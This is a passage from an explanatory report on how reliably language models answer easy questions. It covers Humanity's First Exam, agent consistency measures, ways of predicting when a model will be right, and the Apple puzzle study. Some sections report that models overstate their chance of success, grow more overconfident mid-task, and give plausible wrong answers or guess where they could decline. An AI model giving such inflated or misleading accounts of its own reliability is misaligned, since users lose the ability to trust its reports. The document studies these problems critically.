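of the time. The top five did far better than that. Astra's 97.8% would give 70% if its errors were independent, compared with the 92.4% it scored. Even an accuracy of 98%, the upper end of the range for the five, would give only 72%, and the lowest family score among them was 80.5%.

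So the errors cluster in certain families. Astra gave 3,264 answers (544 prompts, six times each), of which about 72 were wrong if its single-attempt score covers them all. If those errors had been scattered at random, Astra would have lost the credit for about 41 families, but it lost only about ten families' worth, or one for roughly every seven wrong answers. A question that Astra got wrong all six times, in an otherwise perfect family, would produce six. We can't tell from the totals whether the errors came from questions like that or from several in the same family that it sometimes got wrong, but either way Astra is closer to model B than to model A.

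When a model's errors are clustered, it can repeat the same mistake every time it is asked, so checking by asking again can make a wrong answer look more trustworthy than it is. Asking again would be a better check if the errors were independent, because the same wrong answer would rarely come up twice.

The clustering also bears on whether models fail easy tasks because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently, a question Kelly and colleagues ask. A score of 100% on family pass@4 seems to favour the second explanation, but how strongly depends on the scoring rule. If one right answer among the 16 is enough, a model could reach 100% while failing one question in a family every time. If each of the four prompts needs a right answer, Astra must have solved every question in the exam at least some of the time, and its errors would look more like lapses than missing abilities.

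The scores are less precise than one would expect from 3,264 answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the researchers computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole families 10,000 times. This keeps related answers together, which many analyses of GSM-Symbolic failed to do. With only 136 families, the 95% interval for Astra's score should run from about 88% to 97%.

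Some coverage of the exam has confused families with questions. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026), Rojas writes that roughly one in thirteen easy questions trips up the best model on repeated tries. That figure is the share of families for which Astra lost credit. On a single attempt at a single question, Astra was wrong about one time in 45.

### Questions that had already defeated a model

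The exam's questions are not a representative sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media, used a pilot set of 500 prompts to sort the skills into 23 narrow types, and then wrote new questions for each type. Each new seed question had to test only one skill, and reviewers had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could do it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would seem absurd.

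The remaining requirement, which has the largest effect on the scores, was that at least one of 20 model answers to the question be wrong. In May and June 2026, the researchers put each candidate question four times to each of five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1. Every requirement was met by 321 seed questions, and the final exam covers 20 of the 23 types.

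Any easy question that all five models answered perfectly is therefore missing from the exam, and most questions people ask may well be like that. Suppose, to pick an arbitrary ratio, that the writers drafted ten questions for each one that got through, and that Astra always answers the other nine correctly. Its error rate on all the drafts would be 0.22%, a tenth of its error rate on the exam. The exam shows that the best models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy, but users can't work out from its scores how often to expect one.

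The rule also admits some questions by luck. If each of the five models had a 2% chance of error on every attempt, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers would be

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

A third of such questions would pass the filter, even though no model is particularly weak on them. Questions that expose a real weakness pass much more often, so the exam contains both kinds.

The choice of the five models may also have affected the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share some weaknesses with their predecessors, questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models had more chances to be included than questions that are hard for OpenAI's. OpenAI's models took the first two places. They may be better at these tasks, and the size of any bias is unknown, but a panel with equal numbers of models from each company would have made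 the comparison fairer.

Google DeepMind is running a public competition until December 15, with prizes worth $50,000, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and it expects the winning entries to shape future versions of the exam. If each new version contains questions chosen because the latest models fail them, scores could stay about the same from one version to the next even as models improve. Developers could also raise their models' scores by training them on the questions, so the researchers have kept 432 of the 544 prompts private.

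### Most of the errors involve pictures

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas reports that the two largest groups are misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

Part of the reason is that the exam has more image prompts (316) than text-only ones (228). Image prompts make up 58% of the exam but account for at least 73% of the errors, so models were wrong at least about twice as often on them as on text-only prompts. Only three of the 136 families test plain arithmetic.

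Errors on questions about images are weaker evidence about a model's understanding than errors on text. A model that counts five mugs when there are four may understand counting well but have misread the picture. The user gets a wrong answer either way, but the model might have answered a text-only version correctly.

Letting the models reason for longer helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones. One likely explanation is that longer reasoning still starts from the same misread picture. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) reports that more computing time doesn't solve the problem, but Kelly and colleagues found only that it helps far less with images. The amount of reasoning still affects the ranking, and Rojas points out that models could change places as developers adjust their settings.

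The models also had no web search and could not run code. Running a short program might have helped considerably on tasks that consist of manipulating symbols by a rule, as McCoy and colleagues suggested for shift ciphers.

### Whether people would pass

The exam's premise is that anyone should get these questions right every time, but the people who helped check them were apparently not held to that standard. For every seed question in the final set, at least three of four independent raters gave the right answer, and the raters' average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%. The top five models all scored higher than that on single attempts.

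If the 90.8% covers only the final set, about 37% of the questions must have received a wrong answer from one of the four raters, because no question could have more than one wrong answer. That seems like a lot for questions meant to be easy, though a rater who answers simple counting questions for an hour will make careless mistakes.

No one has published human scores for 16 answers per family, but we can estimate some limits from the single-attempt figure. If people's errors were independent, they would get all 16 right 0.908^16 ≈ 21% of the time. That is surely too low, since people usually repeat their answer when asked the same question again right away. If they always repeated their answers, and made independent errors on the four versions, they would get all 16 right 0.908^4 ≈ 68% of the time.

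If the raters were as accurate on the variations as on the seeds, the average rater could not have gotten all 16 answers right more than 90.8% of the time, because nobody gets all 16 right more often than they get any one of them right. Astra's 92.4% is above that limit. The comparison is with four raters of unknown diligence, and a careful person with time to check might get nearly everything right. Still, the exam doesn't show that the best models are less dependable than people on these questions. Most people would be surprised by the kind of mistake the models make, partly because the researchers selected the questions for it.

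### Agents that do the same job several times

The all-correct measure comes from tests of *agents*, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench*, under the name pass^k, for customer service agents. In each task, a second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while it changes bookings or issues refunds. The grader then compares the company's database with the state it should be in. Even the best agents of the time, such as those based on GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and in the retail part, pass^8 was below 25%.

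A company that handles thousands of such requests cares more about pass^k than pass@k, because letting the agent try again doesn't undo a wrong refund. Pass@k is more useful when someone can easily check each attempt and keep a good one, for example when a program has to pass a set of tests.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues extended the idea with 12 measures of four qualities: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted each task five times, using 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The other 24 airline tasks contained errors, such as a wrong answer key.

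Their measure of *outcome consistency* is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two. On this measure, the invented model B from above would score 1 and model A about 0.40, although both are right 75% of the time. (Rabanser and colleagues corrected a mistake in this calculation after readers of an early version pointed it out, so figures quoted from that version may differ.)

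All 15 models showed only modest outcome consistency, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. This happened even though the researchers turned off the random choice of tokens for models that allowed it. Some variation remains because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group and order calculations. That grouping and order can change with the number of other requests a server is handling. A small difference early in a task can then lead the agent to take different steps later.

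The study's most widely relevant finding is that, across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. This finding depends on how the study defines overall reliability, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Two-thirds of the consistency score reflects whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money on each attempt, so an agent that always gets the right result but takes different steps loses points. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users may want to leave the steps out of the score.

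An agent that fails a task every time scores a perfect 1 on outcome consistency. If it improves enough to succeed half the time, its score falls to about 0.2. Some gains in ability therefore lower the score, which may be one reason the smaller models were often at least as consistent as the larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason. They think larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Pass^k doesn't have this scoring problem, because failures never raise it.

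In the robustness tests, most agents coped well when the researchers made their tools fail 20% of the time. Many were more sensitive to reworded instructions, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", than to these failures. Paraphrasing made hardly any difference on the school problems and Wikipedia facts discussed earlier, so good results with paraphrased questions may not carry over to agents. The most recent models did modestly better.

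The models' stated confidence also became more accurate. An agent can correctly estimate how often it fails without identifying which tasks it failed. Recent models generally got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse.

Errors in the benchmark also affect these results. Accuracy was much higher on the 26 correct airline tasks than on the full set of 50, as was predictability for nearly every agent, but consistency didn't reliably improve. Predictability suffers from a wrong answer key because an agent that solves the task and reports high confidence looks overconfident. With only 26 tasks left, small differences between agents on τ-bench mean little, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns more generally that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the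 judge.

### From single answers to long tasks

Kelly and colleagues limited Humanity's First Exam to tasks that take a single answer so that the scores would reflect the model and not the tools around it. Rojas argues that a model with 96–98% accuracy on a single try can still fail most multi-step tasks, because small errors compound. If errors were independent and could not be corrected, the model would fail more often than not once a task had 17 steps at 96% accuracy, 23 at 97% or 35 at 98%.

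Those numbers are a poor guide to performance on real tasks. The exam's questions are harder for models than most easy steps, since a model had already failed each seed. Errors also cluster, so if a task includes only steps the model handles well, failure could be much less likely than the calculation implies. If the task includes one of the model's persistent weaknesses, the model could fail nearly every time. An agent may also notice and fix a mistake, or a mistake at one step may lead to another at the next.

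GAIA provides some direct evidence, because its tasks come in three levels of difficulty, from a simple lookup to the coordination of several tools. Rabanser and colleagues found that as difficulty increased, outcomes became steadily less consistent for some models and more consistent for others. A model that fails the hardest tasks every time would also show a rise in consistency, so a rise does not necessarily mean better performance. For most models, the cost of a task became less predictable at the higher levels, and their confidence predicted success somewhat less well.

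Predicting success on a long task from scores on short questions also requires knowing how often an agent catches its own mistakes before they do damage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists the ability to recover among the qualities to test in systems that act on the outside world. The fault test by Rabanser and colleagues covers only recovery from failures of the agent's tools, which usually come with an error message. When a model misreads a picture or picks the wrong booking, it gets no sign of the mistake.

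## Predicting where a model will answer correctly next

Users often get no sign that a model has made a mistake, so it would help them to know beforehand which questions it is likely to get wrong. A benchmark score is of little use for this because it implies the same chance of success for every question. A more specific prediction can come from the user's impression of the language model, a statistical model fitted to its past answers, or the language model itself.

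### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people predict where a language model will answer correctly. Each person in their survey read a question and estimated how likely a model was to answer it correctly. The person then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey named no models, so that one answer was all respondents knew about the model. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. They use the term *human generalization function* for the way people get from one observed answer to a belief about another question.

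Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages, and after each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs more likely to change people's estimates. BERT could predict fairly well whether people would revise their estimates on new pairs, so the revisions follow a pattern. It predicted that people revise more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

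People's inferences were sometimes reasonable but wrong. After Llama 2 70B answered an economics question that required a calculation, respondents became more confident that it could do plain arithmetic, but it failed the arithmetic problem they were asked about. It also solved a puzzle about who ended up in which position on a football team, then failed an almost identical one.

Mistakes like these can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models, the first of which can do all arithmetic and nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The same user sees the second model solve a multivariable calculus problem and assumes it can do any mathematics. If the user then gives it equal numbers of all three kinds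 of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their answers. For each question, y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the probability of success that people would expect. The score is the average of

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

divided by the highest value it could have. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). The best at 99% was Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, with 0.392.

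The reversal is small. With α = 99, the score is roughly the average of 1 − b over the questions a model got wrong, so people would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca almost the same. The difference is only a point or two, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's estimates of what people would believe. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 misleads people more than weaker models do, but better evidence that people are too confident about the questions that any of the eight models will fail.

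All eight models date from 2023 or earlier. The other experiments on how people judge AI systems do not replicate the survey, but some help explain the result. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI system's. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, describes an experiment with 577 participants. Those who saw an AI system make more mistakes in drawing diagrams relied on it less, but relying on a model less overall is different from knowing which questions not to ask it.

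### Errors on easy questions and answers in place of refusals

If models mostly failed on questions that people find hard, a user could avoid most errors by asking only easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this strategy in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, using 32 models from the GPT, Llama and BLOOM families released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and everyday tasks such as reformatting a list. The researchers placed every question on one difficulty scale, based on how often people expected an average person to fail.

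Models got fewer questions right on average as the questions became harder for people, but human difficulty poorly predicted where a model would make no mistakes. No Llama model reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level of any task, after correcting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. It came close to having a range of difficulty without mistakes only in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

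Later models also behaved differently when they couldn't answer. Zhou and colleagues sorted responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Early models often gave avoidant responses, but these had almost disappeared by GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced many of them. Models did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones.

Much of the early models' avoidance was text that didn't answer the question, such as an irrelevant continuation, so it doesn't mean that they were better at detecting questions they couldn't answer. Still, a user can see at once that such a response is useless, while a plausible wrong answer needs checking. When the researchers asked people to check answers, the people accepted wrong ones so often that almost no range of difficulty counted as safe. The exceptions were easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify.

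The study left out models that use tools or reason at length, so it describes an earlier generation. In an online follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These anecdotes show only that the problems had not disappeared by late 2024. Humanity's First Exam is stronger evidence about current models. Even GPT-6.2 Astra made occasional mistakes on it, so current models still get easy questions wrong, though much less often than earlier ones.

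### Rating what a question demands

A single difficulty scale can't distinguish a question that requires rare knowledge from one that requires a long chain of reasoning. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes ADeLe, a larger project also led by Zhou, which rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven measure general abilities such as logical reasoning, five measure areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, following written instructions with examples.

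The ratings run from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5. With each step up the scale, roughly a tenth as many people could meet the demand. In a sample of 900 ratings, GPT-4o agreed well with the consensus of five human raters, though all five were among the study's authors.

The researchers then measured how the success of each of 15 language models falls as the demand on each scale rises. For each scale, they took only the questions rated at least as high on that scale as on any other, grouped them by level, and calculated the share that the model got right at each level. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these shares. The model's *ability* on that scale is the level at which the curve reaches 50%. In the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get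 more than half of the questions right at level 4 and fewer than half at level 5. Even below level 4.3, it can't be trusted to answer every question correctly.

A common formula for such a curve is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (d − a))),

where d is the demand, a is the ability and k sets how steeply success falls. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. For the hard half of OlymMATH, an olympiad-level benchmark, typical demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. The table uses 5, 5 and 4 for OlymMATH and sets k at 1.5, both chosen for illustration.

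| | GSM8K | OlymMATH Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction if only quantitative reasoning matters | 98% | 32% |
| Prediction if the model must meet all three demands independently | 97% | 5% |
| Actual accuracy | 90.5% | 13.3% |

Either calculation correctly predicts that the model does well on one benchmark and badly on the other, but neither gives the exact figure. Other scales can matter too. The same model scored 59.1% on GPQA, slightly below its 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH, although GPQA requires less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the specialist scientific knowledge that GPQA also requires.

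The researchers used a *random forest*, which averages the results of many decision trees, to predict whether a language model would answer a given question correctly. They trained a separate forest for each model on that model's right and wrong answers. Each forest takes the 18 ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess, and gives a probability of success.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

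A good predictor should give higher probabilities to the questions a model will get right. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a predictor that uses only the model's average accuracy scores 0.5. The table gives results from Zhou and colleagues' preprint for six of the 15 models.

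| Model | Model's own accuracy | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Weighted average of all 15 | – | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

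The last column covers benchmarks that the researchers left out of training entirely, so it comes closest to asking a model a new kind of question. The predictor still did much better than chance on these. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to predict success from the text of the question matched it on familiar benchmarks (0.84) but fell further on new ones (0.69). A simpler predictor that used the average meaning of the words fell to 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Both had apparently learned features of particular benchmarks that didn't help on others.

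Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, describes the method as about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on new tasks. That figure appears to be the AUROC on familiar benchmarks (0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama), not the share of answers the method predicted correctly. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama.

The three reasoning models in the table had the largest drops on new benchmarks. For o1, the predictor ranked the pair of questions in the wrong order 29% of the time. The researchers suggest that the battery had too few very hard questions, because the best models still answered many level 5 questions correctly. They also think that 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands. If they are right, more varied questions would improve the predictions, but they haven't yet shown this for models from late 2026.

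A predictor also needs to be *calibrated*, meaning that the model should get about 90% of questions right among those where the predictor gives it a 90% chance. The average gap between predicted and actual success was about 1 percentage point on familiar benchmarks and 4 points on new ones. A 4-point error hardly matters to someone choosing between two models for brainstorming, but it matters a great deal to someone who can accept only one wrong answer in a hundred.

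Some weaknesses would probably not show up in the ratings at all. GPT-4 was far worse at decoding a cipher with a shift of 2 than one with a shift of 3, although both tasks require the same reasoning. A rater might notice that a shift of 2 is slightly less common, but would hardly expect such a large difference. The scales also cover only text, so they can't predict the errors in reading pictures that made up most of the failures on Humanity's First Exam.

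### Models that forecast their own success

Asking the model to predict its own success would be simpler, because this needs no ratings or record of past answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks and, in separate queries, attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still gave higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't, so their estimates were better than chance at telling the two apart. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily.

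Overconfidence does damage even when a model can tell hard tasks from easy ones. In a second experiment, the models received nine programming contracts in turn and could accept or decline each one. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and each model was able to solve about half of the tasks. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance to every task it can solve and 70% to every task it can't. It distinguishes them perfectly, but both figures are above 50%, so it accepts every contract and makes no money on average. If it lowered all its estimates by 30 points, it would accept only the tasks it can solve and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. (These estimates are invented.)

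The models saw the results of the contracts they accepted, so they could have made such a correction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it would succeed at. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its average profit stayed near zero. All the models remained overconfident to some degree. The main problem was their estimates of their own success, since their decisions mostly made sense given those estimates.

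Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 500 software problems, asking each model to estimate its chance of success after every action. For most models, the forecasts didn't improve much as they learned more about the task, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it went on, and models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. A model's growing confidence partway through a task therefore gives the user little reason to trust the result.

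These models are at least a year old, and the first two experiments turned off written reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before forecasting. Newer models may do better, though Rabanser and colleagues' results for agents suggest whether they do depends on the task.

A model's estimates can also be consistent but wrong. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, one of which involved patients who might have kidney disease. The models gave a probability in response to some questions and a decision, such as whether to order a test, in response to others. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the rest well. A user could therefore often use such a model's stated probability to predict what it would recommend, but would need medical data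 to know whether the recommendation was correct.

### How often models guess

A model can also act on its own forecast by declining questions it expects to get wrong. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The company calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues used essentially the same ratio in 2024, when GPT-4 hardly ever declined.

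The leading models of late 2026 differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra had the best scores on Humanity's First Exam, so a model can be very dependable on easy questions and still guess often when it doesn't know a fact.

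The company calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose two models both answer 60% of the questions correctly. If the first answers 59% of the rest wrongly and declines the others, 23.6% of its responses are wrong, and 72% of the answers it gives are right. If the second answers 4% of the rest wrongly, 1.6% of its responses are wrong and 97% of its answers are right, so its willingness to answer is a much better sign that its answer is right.

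A model could get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so users also need to look at accuracy. These rates may not apply to other kinds of question, since a model that declines to guess a date may still calculate confidently from an impossible premise.

### When a prediction justifies relying on an answer

Of the three kinds of predictor, the statistical one has the best supporting evidence. It gives a probability for each question and has stayed reasonably accurate on benchmarks outside its training data. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models' own uncertainty estimates did no better than outside predictors. The ranking is provisional because none of these studies compared people, statistical models and self-forecasts on the same questions.

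Even a good statistical predictor justifies relying on a model's answers only under fairly strict conditions. Each predictor learns from one model's results, so the user needs one fitted to the same model, with the same reasoning setting and tools. The training questions should include combinations of demands similar to those in the new question. The user should then test the predictions on a sample of real questions from the intended use and measure how often the model fails when the predictor predicts success. If the model answers about 300 of these predicted successes without an error, the rule of three supports an error rate below 1% for such questions, as long as they are independent and future questions come from the same mix.

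Few individual users can do all this, but a company that sends a model thousands of similar questions can. It could let the model answer the questions it seems likely to get right and send the rest to a person. The model's own confidence estimates could help with the sorting if the company first records how often the model is right at each level of stated confidence and corrects for the usual overconfidence.

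A person's general impression of a model is the weakest basis for trusting an unchecked answer. It may be good enough when a mistake does little harm or is easy to see, as with an anagram. For a single unusual question with serious consequences, such as the rare disease in Queloz and Beckmann's example, there may be no comparable results for testing any of these predictions. The doctor then needs evidence for the diagnosis itself, such as a laboratory test or a second opinion, even if the predictor or the model reports high confidence.

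## What right and wrong answers show about understanding

A user who can't predict whether a model will answer the next question correctly may ask instead whether it understands the subject. Its past answers can make its understanding look better or worse than it is. Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone is able to do, from *performance*, what they do under the conditions of a given test. A student who knows how to do long division may still fail an exam because time ran out or a question had a misprint. A dispute over a 2025 study from Apple shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model lacked the ability or the test was flawed.

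### Apple's puzzle study

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that researchers can lengthen without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

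The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and used a simulator to check every move. Standard models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

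Two other results seemed to rule out simple explanations. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, accuracy did not improve. They concluded that current reasoning models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

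### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. The Apple study had included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them. The objection is right, and the revised version of the study stops at five pairs.

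Lawsen also argues that the models reached their output limit. A move takes about ten tokens to write down, so the solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit. But eight disks need only about 2,600, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before they reached the limit. Lawsen suggests that they cut their answers short, citing replies in which the model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid excessive length. That may explain some unfinished answers but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that in failed attempts at eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255.

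Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. The result shows that the models could state the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could follow it, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could write from memory. Models had already stated definitions of literary techniques correctly and then failed to apply them.

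### What survived re-testing

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To remove the problem of output length, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and then continued from the resulting position. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

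The results for River Crossing were very different. When tested only on solvable puzzles, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, with every actor staying with their own agent. Repeating this moves all 100 pairs in 197 crossings. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has few solutions and no simple pattern. The model also had little trouble with boats for two. Shojaee and colleagues defend their River Crossing result by pointing to failures with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings, but those failures evidently don't extend to all reasoning models, even of the same year.

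Later work found abrupt declines in newer models too. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, among them GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. The researchers reason that a model that matches patterns should fail suddenly, rather than getting gradually worse as it would if it followed an algorithm.

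For the Tower of Hanoi, that inference doesn't work. If a model has the same chance p of getting each move right, its chance of completing the puzzle is

p^(2^n − 1),

a formula that Utsho and colleagues give themselves. With p at 99%, the model would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and nine disks less than 1%. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that follows the right method with an occasional slip will also appear to collapse.

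Still, one part of the Apple study's original finding has held up: accuracy fell more steeply than a constant error rate per move would produce. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time makes roughly one error in 600 moves, and at that rate it would solve eight disks 66% of the time. The models did well up to five or six disks, but DeepSeek-R1 solved only 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. So the models probably made more errors per move as the puzzle grew, even when they had room for more output and the prompt included the method.

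Whether the models lacked an ability is a different question. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system that solved 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Each request asked for one move and included only the information needed for it. The system discarded badly formed answers and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and has only one wrong rival, it wins with probability

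1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 99% and k at 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 votes, so the chance of finishing a million moves without an error would be only about one in three. With k at 4, the chance is about 99%.

Fairly small models without reasoning training could do every step of the task, given a clean start and a way to outvote mistakes. But people had decided how to divide the task, so the result doesn't show that the models could have organised the work themselves. The Apple puzzles therefore exposed a weakness in carrying out long procedures, which is narrower than an inability to reason.

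Correct answers can also mislead. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, until a psychologist showed that it was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the case as a warning in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Queloz and Beckmann cite a similar case in GPT-2, a small language model that researchers had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. It did so reliably, but it relied partly on the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad reviews, and swapping the name often reversed its answer.

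### The argument that text alone has no meaning

Some philosophers and linguists think that no pattern of answers could show that a language model understands. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the person looks up the characters by their shapes and copies out the replies the book prescribes. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it too only manipulates symbols by rule.

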